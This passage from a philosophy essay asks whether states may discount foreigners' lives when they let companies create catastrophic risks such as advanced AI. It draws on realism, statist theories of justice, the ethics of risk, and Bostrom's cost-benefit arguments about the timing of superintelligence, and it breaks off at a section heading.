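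Cohen makes the same point with the head of a drug company, who has no obligation to the other shareholders to sell thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, even if that would make the most money. A Mafia hitman likewise has no duty to murder someone just because his employers want that person dead. The same limit applies to Kennan's own comparison with a lawyer, who may fight hard for a rich client against a poor stranger who needs the money more, but may not poison the stranger.

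A realist could answer that courts protect clients but not states. This repeats the argument from assurance, which still does not excuse harm to people who pose no threat.

Kennan mainly criticised the American habit of correcting other governments' conduct. He did not claim that a government may do anything that benefits its people, and he wrote the article partly because readers had taken him to favour an amoral or even immoral foreign policy. He argued that a government is not responsible for the absence of a change it lacks the power to compel, but that it does have power over its own conduct, so morality has a place there.

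Kennan also thought that some of the strongest moral rules are prohibitions, as in the Ten Commandments. He warned that a state is open to moral reproach if it treats other countries' security needs as less legitimate than its own. This position is close to the "avoid harm" rule that Goodin found in international law. A government that followed Kennan could refuse to spend money on foreigners' welfare, but it would have trouble defending a decision to endanger them for profit.

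Hans Morgenthau's position is less clear. Cohen quotes him as calling the national interest the only guiding star for statesmen, and in the 1978 edition of his best-known book, *Politics Among Nations*, he still wrote that a state has no right to let moral disapproval get in the way of successful political action. But he meant disapproval of infringements of liberty. He was warning governments not to risk their nation's survival to condemn or correct such wrongs, which is different from permitting them to kill people who threaten nobody.

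In the same book, Morgenthau also described moral rules that stop statesmen from even considering certain methods, however useful. He thought these rules protected human life most effectively in peacetime, and contrasted modern governments with Renaissance Venice, which had plotted to assassinate foreign rulers. He was partly describing what statesmen felt bound by, and he believed such restraints had weakened, but the passage still shows that he recognised moral limits on killing. Beitz complains that Morgenthau sometimes let a nation's own morality limit its interest, which is inconsistent with making that interest the highest standard. This inconsistency makes Morgenthau a poor authority for setting *w* at 0.

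### When the danger is shared

A realist who gives outsiders no weight still has reasons to regulate a technology that could kill everyone, since the dead would include the state's own people. Kennan argued this way about the two dangers he considered supreme, a major war between industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment. He wrote that the worst the Soviet Union could do to the United States, short of nuclear war, would be a far smaller tragedy than failing to deal with these dangers in time. He thought national interest was reason enough to give them priority, "quite aside from morality". On this view, how strict the rules should be depends on how the risk to compatriots compares with what they gain from the technology.

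A realist also cares how other governments react, since they may restrict trade, stop sharing intelligence or threaten to attack a dangerous facility. But in the running example, nobody would be left to retaliate after the catastrophe, so other states could influence the decision only by acting beforehand, while the danger was still uncertain and perhaps secret. The threat of retaliation is more effective when a disaster would kill many foreigners but leave their governments intact.

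Kennan himself appealed to more than national interest. He asked whether there was something sacrilegious about staking the whole human world on the comforts, fears and rivalries of a single generation. A realist who recognises no duties beyond the state can agree with his policy only for other reasons.

### When only weak outsiders are in danger

National interest protects outsiders much less when they are weak and they alone bear the risk. Suppose a company wants to test a new technology at sea, near remote islands where 50,000 people live. The test has a 1-in-100 chance of killing all of them, which amounts to 500 expected deaths, and it endangers nobody else. The islands have no army, little trade and no powerful allies. The test would bring the company's home state some tax revenue.

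A government that sets *w* at 0 and accepts no constraint has almost no reason to refuse the test. Other countries might think badly of it and become less willing to cooperate, but that depends on who finds out and how much they care. If everyone would blame the deaths on a natural disaster, the government no longer has this reason to refuse, though just as many islanders would die. Kennan's prohibitions and Morgenthau's moral limits would both count against the test, but neither comes from the national interest.

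The government cannot justify the test by fear either. Hobbes's gladiators had reason to fear one another because even the weakest could kill the strongest, but the islanders cannot hurt the state. The state also has nothing to gain by sparing them. A realist can therefore permit the test only by holding that nobody has a duty unless keeping it benefits them. That view would leave the islanders without a claim against the state, but it would also leave any minority of compatriots without one if the majority could safely abuse them.

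## Does the duty not to kill bind those who reject duties to aid?

The islanders near the sea test have a complaint only if a state owes something to people who cannot hurt it and whom it has no duty to help. Many people who reject duties to aid foreigners think that states do owe them something, namely not to kill them. An argument that starts there would bind statists as well as cosmopolitans:

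1. People owe the duty not to kill the innocent to every person, not only to fellow members of their state.
2. Exposing someone to a serious risk of death without their consent breaches that duty, unless something justifies it.
3. A state that lets its companies create such a risk is responsible for it.
4. Gains to compatriots do not justify it.
5. So even a statist government may not discount outsiders' deaths when it decides whether to let its companies create the risk.

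The argument leaves a government free to keep *w* at 0 for benefits. It forbids only relaxing the constraint on endangering outsiders.

Someone may doubt that a mere risk can wrong anyone, or that permitting a danger amounts to imposing it, and still accept premises 1 and 4. One would expect statists to object to those two premises, since they are about who is owed the duty and what can override it.

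### What statists say about harming outsiders

Rajczi, in *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice*, defines "Minimalism" as the view that people have few or no positive duties to the foreign poor. Rajczi counts Miller, Rawls and Nagel as minimalists and guesses that most Americans are too, but admits that polls rarely include the question that would settle it. Even the strictest minimalist, who thinks we owe the foreign poor no help, accepts a duty not to harm them.

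Nagel's 2005 essay confines demands for equality to the state, but it also holds that states have a right to be left alone only if they do not harm others (Nagel 2015, *El problema de la justicia global*, a Spanish translation). He thinks that some rights, such as the right to bodily integrity, exist before any state does and limit what any person or group may do to any other. People have these rights whether or not they belong to a political community.

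Nagel thinks states owe foreigners little, but the duty not to kill sets a minimum. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) quotes a passage in which he says a government may turn migrants away as long as its policies "do not violate their prepolitical human rights". A policy that kills them would violate those rights.

Nagel's reason for the floor applies to everyone, regardless of citizenship. Everyone has an enormous interest in a general immunity from being killed or enslaved, and respecting the same immunity in others usually requires little sacrifice. Occasionally it requires people to give up their lives, because nobody may kill an innocent person to save their own life. He argues that the right gives each person a protected status, and denies that this is a utilitarian sum. Nagel (2008), in *The Value of Inviolability*, again treats negative rights as belonging equally to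 everyone.

Miller thinks shared nationality matters in itself, but in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (Miller 2005) he argues that states must be strictly impartial where the duty to respect human rights forbids harm. A state may not violate foreigners' basic rights, even to secure large benefits for its own people. It may give its members' interests more weight when the duty requires it to supply resources or to protect people from violations by third parties.

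So Miller accepts premises 1 and 4 more or less as they stand, but his division also gives a statist government a way to defend the discount. If a dangerous company is a third party, regulating it is protection, and Miller lets a state favour its own people when it provides protection. Whether his view supports the argument therefore depends on premise 3.

Rawls's position is less clear. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he limited how a people may fight as well as when. He held that the civilians of an aggressive state are not responsible for their leaders' war, and he condemned the fire-bombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as very grave wrongs. But as Nagel points out, the moral units of Rawls's theory are peoples, and what a society's members owe to foreigners is mediated by the relations between their societies. Under Premise 1, the duty is owed directly to persons. Nagel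 prefers that version and derives the limits on what a state may do abroad from universal human rights. The difference would matter to someone who belongs to no people that others recognise. In practice, Rawls's insistence on human rights, even in war, brings him close to Nagel.

Blake derives claims to fair shares from state coercion, but *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) argues that everyone has a claim to the conditions of an autonomous life. This is why, as Nagel summarises him, Blake treats absolute deprivation abroad as an international concern but not relative deprivation. Killing someone ends their autonomy altogether, and nothing in Blake's reasoning makes killing easier to justify when the victim is in another country.

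### Libertarians and the basis of the duty

Libertarians reject duties to aid more completely than any of these writers, at home as well as abroad. *Basic Positive Duties of Justice and Narveson's Libertarian Challenge* (Gilabert 2006) examines the views of Jan Narveson, a philosopher who titled his article on the world's poor "We Don't Owe Them a Thing!". Narveson thinks that helping people in severe need is at best a virtue, and that nobody may force the rich to do it unless the rich caused the need. But he also thinks that everyone owes everyone else, whatever country they live in, a duty not to harm them, and that others may enforce this duty.

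The libertarian reason for rejecting duties to aid also supports a duty not to kill. Libertarians object to compulsory aid because taxing people to feed strangers takes what rightfully belongs to the taxpayers, which is itself a kind of harm. A libertarian who denied the duty not to harm foreigners would need to explain why that duty protects only taxpayers.

Narveson's basis for the duty is less secure. He thinks moral rules are those that rational people would accept because everyone does better under them, and that a ban on harming one another is such a rule. Gilabert argues that this reasoning cannot justify even the negative rights that libertarians want to protect. Narveson's reasoning also leaves the islanders without a claim, as the Hobbesian appeal to self-interest does, because a powerful state gains almost nothing from a bargain with them. Premise 1 needs a different foundation,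 such as Nagel's protected status or Nozick's idea that individuals simply have rights.

These writers reach the same prohibition from very different starting points, which is some evidence for it. But they are a handful of academics in a broadly liberal tradition, and their agreement would not persuade a radical realist. It does mean that a government can't avoid premise 1 just by declaring itself statist.

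### Harm that has not happened yet

The German philosopher Thomas Pogge has tried to base an argument about world poverty on this shared ground. In *"Assisting" the Global Poor* (2004), he objects that citizens of rich countries tend to discuss the distant needy in terms of how much to give away. In his view, these citizens have obligations to reduce the harm they will cause and to compensate for the harm they do cause, and such obligations are very different in nature from a duty to assist.

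This can persuade a minimalist only if rich countries did the harm. In one argument, Pogge cites conquest, slavery, genocide and colonial rule, and calls for compensation. Rajczi replies that many minimalists deny that such old wrongs still create debts. Nobody can say with much confidence who is worse off because of them, by how much, or who ought to pay. Many of today's poor would not exist if history had gone differently.

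A dangerous technology raises few of these problems. The harm lies in the future, most of the people at risk are already alive, and the companies can be identified. Someone who thinks that all debts from the eighteenth century have lapsed can still object to a danger that a company would create next year. But compensation is even less useful here than in Pogge's case. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so a state could respect the duty only beforehand.

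### What special ties add

Pogge also argued, in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), that special ties can increase what people owe their associates but cannot decrease what they owe everyone else. A man who marries takes on new duties to his wife but is no freer to drive carelessly past strangers. If ties did weaken duties to outsiders, ten robbers could make their robberies less wrong by swearing brotherhood.

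This looks too strong as a claim about aid. The newly married man may well give less to charity than he should have given when single, and most people would not blame him. Pogge allows for this, since he accepts that people may protect their families and compatriots before foreigners. He ranks the duty not to wrong anyone above all these duties to protect, and his limit is most convincing for that duty.

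The legal rules that Goodin collected go a step further, because under them a tie can make it easier to impose a burden on someone. Suppose the British government needs a merchant ship to supply its troops. With compensation, it may requisition a British ship even in Dutch waters. It may not requisition a Dutch ship even in British waters, except in an extreme emergency, although it would pay the owner just as much. Nor may it tax foreigners abroad on what they earn there, as it may tax its own citizens, and the long-standing rule exempts foreigners from conscription even when they live in the country. (The United States does conscript foreigners who have settled there permanently.)

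Goodin's explanation is that a special relationship binds both sides. Each citizen benefits from the special duties of the others and must take on some of the burden, so a conscript's service is part of what he owes in return for the protection he has received. Outsiders have not received that protection, so they owe nothing in return. Goodin found this explanation less natural for dirty air and diverted rivers, since bearing them might count as a fair return only in a story "sufficiently rich in lurid details". He also abandoned the underlying idea that the state is a club for mutual benefit.

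One can reject the club model and still hold the more modest view that a burden is easier to justify to someone who shares in its benefits. Conscription matters most here, because it is the only case on Goodin's list in which a state may knowingly send people to their deaths. A state may conscript its own citizens for the common defence, but it may not seize foreigners and send them instead.

In the running example, a government might tell compatriots that a 1-in-10,000 chance of death comes with the jobs and tax revenue. They may not find this persuasive, but they at least receive something. The justification is much weaker for a farmer in Kenya who runs the same risk without sharing those benefits. On this reasoning, exposing foreigners is harder to justify than exposing citizens, which is the reverse of a discount. The argument has limits, because foreigners who use the technology also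 gain something from it. Most of Goodin's cases also concern money and property, so a rule that lets a state tolerate fumes at home does not show that it may let them kill its citizens.

### Killing for the sake of one's own

An obvious challenge to Premise 4 is that people put those they love first when lives are at stake, and almost everyone thinks this is permissible. Goodin retells a story by the eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin in which a great public benefactor and your mother are trapped in a burning house, and you have time to save only one. Godwin would have saved the benefactor, but few readers then or since have agreed with him.

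But as with the rescue ship, permission to save some people first does not include permission to kill others for their sake, even when the tie is much closer than citizenship. A parent whose child needs a new heart may pay for the child's treatment with money that would have saved several strangers' children, but may not kill a stranger for the heart.

Even if Nagel is right that nobody may kill an innocent person to save their own life, it does not necessarily follow that nobody may do so to save someone else's. People may give up their own lives, but a parent may not simply give up a child's. The parent has a duty to save the child, and that duty might override the prohibition on killing even though self-interest cannot.

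The philosopher Seth Lazar defends a view of this kind in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013). Even a just war kills people who have done nothing to lose their right to life. Some are civilians who live near a target, and Lazar thinks many are soldiers. If their rights could never be overridden, no real war would be permissible. Lazar argues that people's duty to protect those they love from the severe harms that war threatens helps to override these rights, and that soldiers act on this duty on behalf of the whole community.

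Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five strangers toward one. If they are right, a duty to save can sometimes override the duty not to kill, at least when the death is a side effect. A parent's duty to save their child is stronger than the duty to save several strangers, so it should sometimes override the duty not to kill as well.

I-beam arithmetic of this sort is not obviously sound for duties.

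If one duty outweighs a second, and the second outweighs a third, it may not follow that the first outweighs the third. A parent may help their child instead of five strangers because none of the strangers has as strong a claim to the parent's help. The person on the side track has a different kind of claim, a claim not to be killed, and the case of the five strangers doesn't show how that claim compares with the child's. Someone can therefore accept both comparisons and still think that a parent may not turn the trolley away from the child and onto two strangers.

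Lazar also denies that these duties license the intentional killing of noncombatants. In his view, they arise from close relationships, not from shared citizenship as such, and they are duties to protect people from severe harm. Cheaper services and higher tax revenue do not protect anyone from severe harm, so his argument gives a government no reason to endanger outsiders to obtain them.

If the technology saved compatriots' lives, say by producing new medicines, a government could set those lives against the deaths abroad and give them extra weight. If it counted one compatriot as heavily as ten outsiders, the technology in the running example would have to save about 113,000 compatriots just to offset the expected deaths. Someone who follows Lazar could think that saving enough compatriots would justify the risk. Miller's strict impartiality would rule out the extra weight.

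Officials may feel that acting for a nation, and not for themselves, changes what they are permitted to do. In *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978), Nagel concedes that acting in a role has some special moral status, but holds that a role's moral effect has been distorted when it encourages illegitimate release from moral restraints. He observes that the public forbids officials to use their power openly to enrich themselves or their families, but is much more relaxed about what they do in their official capacity. Yet if an official may not take a small bribe to pay a daughter's school fees, it is not obvious that the same official may risk strangers' lives for the sake of the national budget.

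### Soldiers and foreign civilians

The most heated dispute about how far a state may prefer its own people is about risk in war. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin ranked the people a state should try to spare when it fights terrorists. Its own civilians come first, then foreign civilians in territory it effectively controls. Its own soldiers come next, ahead of foreign civilians outside its control who take no part in terrorism.

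The preference for soldiers over those last civilians is controversial. Kasher and Yadlin defend it on the ground that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform", often a conscript, and that the state needs a good reason to put him in danger. They also argue that a state without effective control of an area is not responsible for terrorists operating among civilians there.

Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered them in *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009). They imagined that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had seized a kibbutz in northern Israel and was holding civilians there. The captives are Israelis in one version and foreigners in others, including villagers from southern Lebanon in the last. Margalit and Walzer thought that Israeli soldiers should take the same care, and accept the same risks to themselves, in every version. They argued that war is kept limited by the distinction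 between soldiers, who are trained and equipped to injure people, and civilians, who are not, and that this distinction applies whatever the civilians' nationality.

Kasher and Yadlin held to their ranking in a reply, and the dispute has continued. Tan lists Walzer, who opposed the ranking, among the critics of global equality, alongside Nagel, Rawls and Miller. Walzer thinks members of a community owe one another a kind of justice that they do not owe outsiders. He also thinks a soldier should risk his life to avoid killing a foreigner, and he sees no tension between these views.

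Even if Kasher and Yadlin are right, their ranking gives little support to a government that wants to let dangerous companies go ahead. It applies when a state is defending its citizens against people trying to kill them and somebody will be in danger whatever the state does. Nobody is attacking the regulating state. If it refuses a permit, its people miss out on some benefits, but no soldier has to face danger in a foreigner's place.

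Kasher and Yadlin's emphasis on control also counts against the companies. They excuse a state from some responsibility because it does not control the place where the terrorists have chosen to operate. A regulating state controls the territory where the danger begins, even though it does not control Kenya.

Even Rawls and Walzer accept one exception, which Walzer called a supreme emergency. Both applied it to Britain early in the Second World War, when it faced Nazi Germany almost alone and seemed to have no other way to strike back. They thought that bombing German cities might have been permissible then, but not later, when the danger of defeat had passed. So premise 4 holds when a state seeks gains for its own people, but it is less certain when they face a catastrophe. To use the exception, a government would have to show that the disaster was close, that it was on the scale of a Nazi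 victory, and that nothing milder would prevent it. Ordinary commercial rivalry with another country would fall far short of these conditions.

### Withdrawing aid that people rely on

All this assumes that we can tell harming people from ceasing to help them, which is not always easy. In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), the American philosopher Jeff McMahan compared two people who each remove a protection they had provided. In the first case, a Dutch boy plugs a crack in a dyke with his finger to hold back the sea. After many hours he gets bored and hungry and goes home, and the flood drowns the town. In the second, an earthquake cracks a pipe at a factory, and a worker seals it before much poison escapes. A year later he removes the seal, and people die from drinking the poisoned water.

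In McMahan's view, the worker kills people, whereas the boy only lets people die. Both withdrew protection they had provided themselves, but the seal was complete and needed nothing further from the worker, while the dyke would hold only as long as the boy kept his finger in it. It also matters who provided the protection, so a stranger who pulled the boy away from the dyke would have killed the townspeople.

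In January 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in American foreign aid, and by March his administration had cancelled more than four fifths of the programmes of USAID, the main American aid agency. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet, compared USAID spending with death rates in 133 countries over two decades. They projected that the cuts, if they lasted, would lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (range about 8 million to almost 20 million). Earlier that year, in *How Many Lives Does US Foreign Aid Save?*, Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, had used a different method and estimated that American aid saved roughly 3.3 million lives a year before the cuts.

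These are model estimates, and the actual number of deaths depends a good deal on whether other donors and the countries' own governments make up the difference. But even the low end of the range is very large.

On McMahan's test, most of these deaths seem to be cases of letting die. Patients with HIV have to take medicine every day, so the aid the United States supplied worked only while the supply continued. That put the United States in the position of the boy at the dyke. A statist who recognises no duty to aid foreigners could conclude that the cuts broke no constraint, however many people they killed in the looser, everyday sense of the word.

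Reliance complicates this. A rescuer who reaches a drowning man, waves away another boat, and then abandons him leaves him worse off than if she had stayed on shore, even though she may have had no duty to set out. Some patients are in his position if their government built its clinics around American supplies, or if other donors went elsewhere because the Americans were already there. A sudden halt can also kill people who would have lived if their government had had a year to find another supplier.

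The case closest to plain harm was much smaller. The New York Times reported in February 2025 that the order had interrupted American-funded medical trials while volunteers still had experimental drugs or devices in their bodies. In South Africa, some women were testing a device to prevent HIV and pregnancy. Because the researchers had exposed the volunteers to a risk and promised to watch over them, cutting off their care was more than a decision to stop being generous.

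So some of the deaths may fall under the duty not to harm, but the published estimates do not count them separately. They count everyone who would have lived if the aid had continued. The duty not to harm covers a smaller group, those who ended up worse off than if the aid had never come or who died because it stopped without warning.

The comparison with the running example is awkward for anyone who relies on the four premises. The projection in The Lancet is almost eighteen times the 790,000 expected deaths abroad, yet the argument forbids the permit and may not apply to most of the cuts. Singer would take this as proof that nobody should have given up duties to aid. A statist can accept the result, but anyone who defends the cuts on the ground that a country is free to stop helping treats the distinction between helping and harming as very important, and that distinction also applies when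 the country's own companies endanger foreigners.

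## When exposing someone to a risk of death wrongs them

If the state in the running example lets the companies go ahead, there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that nobody dies. Under Premise 2, exposing people to this risk is enough to breach a duty to them, unless something justifies the exposure. A statist who accepts the duty not to kill can still ask what would justify it, and whether so small a risk needs justifying.

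Nobody could live by a rule that forbade exposing anyone else to any chance of death. Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that driving through a town makes it slightly more likely that someone there will die in an accident. Heating a house with coal adds to the smoke that neighbours breathe, and pilots endanger the people they fly over.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked how slight the probability of a harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. He saw that such a cut-off is hard to defend, though it seems the natural solution. People who believe in rights think that stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, although the loss is trivial. If no harm is too small to violate rights, it is hard to see why any probability of harm should be.

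Cut-offs are nonetheless common in practice. Hansson reports that proposals usually treat a risk of death as of little concern if it is below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and that proposed cut-offs above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that people accept these levels, but that this doesn't make them acceptable. The risk in the running example is at the very top of the range of proposed cut-offs.

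Small risks also add up. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said he would accept a 2% chance of human extinction to continue developing AI. Häggström warns that if companies applied that figure to each new model separately, human extinction would be more likely than not after a few dozen releases. If each permit carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, a hundred permits would carry a combined risk of about 1%.

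Hansson therefore starts from a right not to have other people endanger one's health or property, and asks what can override it. The three main answers protect outsiders to very different degrees.

### Adding up benefits and harms

Cost-benefit analysis accepts a risk if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, regardless of who receives them. This works well for common accidents. In Hansson's example, compulsory seat belts cut the expected deaths on a region's roads from 400 a year to 300. Accidents are so frequent that the actual number of deaths will be close to the expected number, so about 100 people who would otherwise have died will survive each year.

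When events are rare, choosing the option with the lower expected death toll doesn't ensure that fewer people will die. Hansson compares a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing fifty people with a 1-in-10 chance of killing one. The first has the lower expected toll, but someone who chooses it cannot know that it will kill fewer people. A government can reply that it makes many such choices and that luck will even out over all of them. Hansson accepts this for a group of decisions such as the safety rules for cars, but not for nuclear war or an ecological threat to human life, because no number of good decisions elsewhere could make up for such a disaster. The running example is also a risk that good decisions elsewhere could not offset.

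The method also leaves out who bears the risk. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman could fix it but would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, or ten expected deaths. Sending the repairman in is better by this method, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

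For outsiders, everything under this method depends on *w*, and even at 1 it contains no constraint.

### Judging the risk from each person's position

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a version of contractualism in which an action is wrong if it cannot be justified to each person it affects, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon considers only the complaints of individuals, and he does not let many small complaints add up to outweigh one large one.

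Suppose a disease will leave every child in a country deaf in one ear, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one child in a million. Beforehand, the vaccine seems in every child's interest, but afterwards the family of a child who died has a far more serious complaint than anyone could have had about partial deafness. Aaron James describes the dilemma this creates for contractualists in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If they consider actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates. If they consider only people's prospects beforehand, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis.

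Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a risk by how it affects each person's prospects. On this view, the farmer in Kenya has no complaint if the technology improves her prospects overall. If it worsens them, a contractualist has to compare her loss with what other people would lose from a ban.

That comparison can favor the compatriots over the farmer. Suppose the technology exposes everyone in the world to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which each person would accept for $1,000 but no less. The technology is worth $5,000 to each compatriot and nothing to the farmer. A ban would therefore leave each compatriot $4,000 worse off, whereas the permit leaves the farmer only $1,000 worse off. Billions of people abroad are in her position, but their complaints are not added together, so the permit stands.

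A contractualist who looks only at prospects would forbid the test at sea. Each islander faces a 1-in-100 chance of death, a hundred times the farmer's, and would want at least $100,000 to accept it, while no compatriot gains nearly that much from the test. Yet the same contractualist might allow the technology, which would cause about 790,000 expected deaths abroad, compared with 500 from the test. The theory protects people well against large individual risks, but it gives nobody a strong complaint against a danger spread thinly over the whole world. A contractualist could avoid this result by giving some weight to outcomes too. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen proposes a mixed view, which counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under.

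### Exchanging risks on fair terms

Hansson looks for a rule that respects each person but still permits driving. He first considers allowing a risk only if the person exposed to it gains more from it than she stands to lose. This rule would forbid strangers to drive in Stockholm, because he gains nothing from their driving. He then proposes letting people exchange risks. Strangers may endanger him by driving because he may endanger them in the same way, and everyone is better off being able to drive.

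The risks need not be of the same kind. One person may live near a factory whose product she never uses, while someone far away lives near the factory that makes the things she does use. But a society could satisfy this rule while a lower class did all the dangerous work and lived only slightly better than it would outside society. Hansson therefore adds that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He called this proposal preliminary and later developed it in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013).

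In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American legal scholar George Fletcher made the related argument that people have a right to compensation when someone injures them through a non-reciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in kind from any they impose in return. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owner can claim for a collision unless the other was careless. People on the ground do not endanger planes, so the owner of a plane that crashes onto a house must pay even if nobody was careless.

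Fletcher explains a well-known English case in the same way. A landowner built a reservoir, and the water broke into an old mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay for the damage. Fletcher thought the courts would have decided otherwise in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common and neighbours endangered one another.

His theory is about who should bear the loss after an accident. Many of the activities he discusses, such as flying and blasting, are reasonable, and a court would not stop them. A non-reciprocal risk may therefore be permissible, but it can't be defended on the ground that everyone imposes similar risks on each other.

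The United States and China may have that defence against each other, since both have companies building frontier AI. They are like the two pilots. Kenya is like the people on the ground, and the danger the pilots posed to each other doesn't help them.

A government might answer that countries exchange risks of many kinds. Ships, flights, power stations and virus laboratories all endanger foreigners, who also benefit from much of what these make possible. Hansson's rule allows such exchanges even if Kenya has no dangerous industry of its own, provided that Kenya receives a fair share of the advantages, which nothing guarantees at present.

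### What a state can offer the people it endangers

A government that exposes its own people to a danger can usually point out that they have a vote, share in the benefits, receive compensation if harmed, and all run similar risks. Each of these considerations is weaker or missing for outsiders.

The farmer has no vote on the permit, and her own government can only protest or bargain on her behalf.

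An outsider exposed to the risk may receive only a small share of the benefits, but some outsiders, such as investors or patients who need a new drug, will gain much more. A regulator who wants to justify the risk by its benefits has to consider how much the outsiders who benefit least will receive, because the average outsider's gain doesn't justify the risk to someone who gets nothing.

Compensation can work across borders when a disaster leaves survivors and the state is willing to pay. But *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who look only at people's prospects fail to show why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation for the harm they suffer. If the practice was a good bet for everyone beforehand, it is unclear what complaint its victims have left.

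A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to compensate, so a government would have to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At $1,000 each, paying the outsiders alone would cost about $7.9 trillion. Poorer people would probably accept less, but then the scheme would be cheap only because they are poor. Paying people also doesn't mean they have agreed to the risk, just as a factory owner doesn't get permission to poison the air by pushing money through a neighbour's letterbox.

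Everyone in the running example faces the same risk, including the officials who sign the permit. That is somewhat reassuring, because people are usually more careful with dangers they share. But the officials are deciding whether the gains to their own country are worth the danger to themselves. Even if they decide the risk is worth taking, it may not be worth taking for someone who gets a much smaller share of those gains.

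### A small chance for each, and everyone at once

A 1-in-10,000 chance of death is small compared with the risks people already run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) puts the yearly chance of death for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at roughly 5 to 8 in 10,000. The technology would add about as much risk as such a person already faces in two months. Even the total of 790,000 deaths can be made to look modest, since about 170,000 people die every day and the total is less than five times that.

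This comparison helps a regulator see how large the risk is, but it can't justify imposing that risk. Someone who poisoned another person could not excuse it by showing that the dose was no more likely to kill them than two months of ordinary life.

It also leaves out how the deaths would occur. A technology that causes separate accidents all over the world could give each outsider the same chance of dying as in the running example.

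| | Separate accidents | One catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each outsider's chance of death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths abroad | about 790,000 | about 790,000 |
| Chance that any outsider dies | practically certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| Most likely number of deaths abroad | about 790,000 | none |
| People left to compensate | survivors and families | nobody |

Someone who only adds up expected deaths must treat the two technologies alike, and so must a contractualist who looks only at each person's prospects. A contractualist who looks at outcomes might even prefer the catastrophe, because it will very likely never harm anyone, whereas the accidents are certain to leave hundreds of thousands of families with a complaint. This preference has some merit, since the catastrophe doesn't single anyone out and everyone shares the same fate.

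But there are good reasons to fear the catastrophe more. After the first few accidents, a government could tighten the rules or withdraw the permit, so it could usually prevent the full toll. A catastrophe that happens all at once gives no such warning. It would also destroy everything that people hope will outlast them, including their children, their countries and what they have spent their lives building. The count of 790,000 leaves out this loss, which falls on people alive now as well as those not yet born.

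Some people distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this figure deserves very serious weight, but he does not call the risk forbidden on that basis alone. There is less reason for distrust when the probability is 1 in 10,000, a level of risk that safety regulators deal with routinely.

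### If outsiders gain too

Outsiders may gain a great deal, contrary to the assumption so far. If the technology produced cheap cures for common diseases, the farmer in Kenya might have more reason to complain about strict rules than about lax ones.

Bostrom makes an argument of this kind about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. People often compare building it to Russian roulette. He thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and begins with a simple model:

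- Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left to live.
- With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
- If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40.

That is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit on *x* would still be about a third. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. In many of these models, the best course is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for months or a few years to test it before full use.

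By the same arithmetic, the running example looks easy to justify. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 40 years reduces each person's life expectancy by about a day and a half. If the technology gave outsiders even two extra days on average, they could expect to gain more life than they lost.

Bostrom also thinks that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Although poor countries have younger populations than rich ones, remaining life expectancy is lower there. A government that delayed the technology to protect its own healthy and comfortable citizens could harm the interests of people abroad who would gladly have accepted the risk.

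I would not dismiss this reply, but it needs more than a favourable average.

Its benefits have to reach the people who are exposed to the risk. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves this question outside the paper's scope, although it is the main question for outsiders. A cure does not lengthen the farmer's life if she cannot afford it, and effective HIV drugs reached most African patients years after they reached patients in rich countries.

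A regulator can also usually delay a technology rather than allow it at once or ban it forever. Suppose strict rules would delay it by a year and halve the danger, preventing about 410,000 expected deaths worldwide. If the technology would prevent 1% of all deaths, the delay would lead to about 620,000 deaths, more than the rules would prevent. If it would prevent half of 1%, the delay would lead to about 310,000 deaths and be worth it. (This comparison ignores how many years each person has left.) So the argument from benefits can favour either side, depending on what the technology does and how much safer a delay makes it.

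*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not recommend any particular policy. When Bostrom introduced the paper on an online forum, he wrote that anyone who wants to know the best timing overall must also consider other important factors.

### Whether benefit is enough without consent

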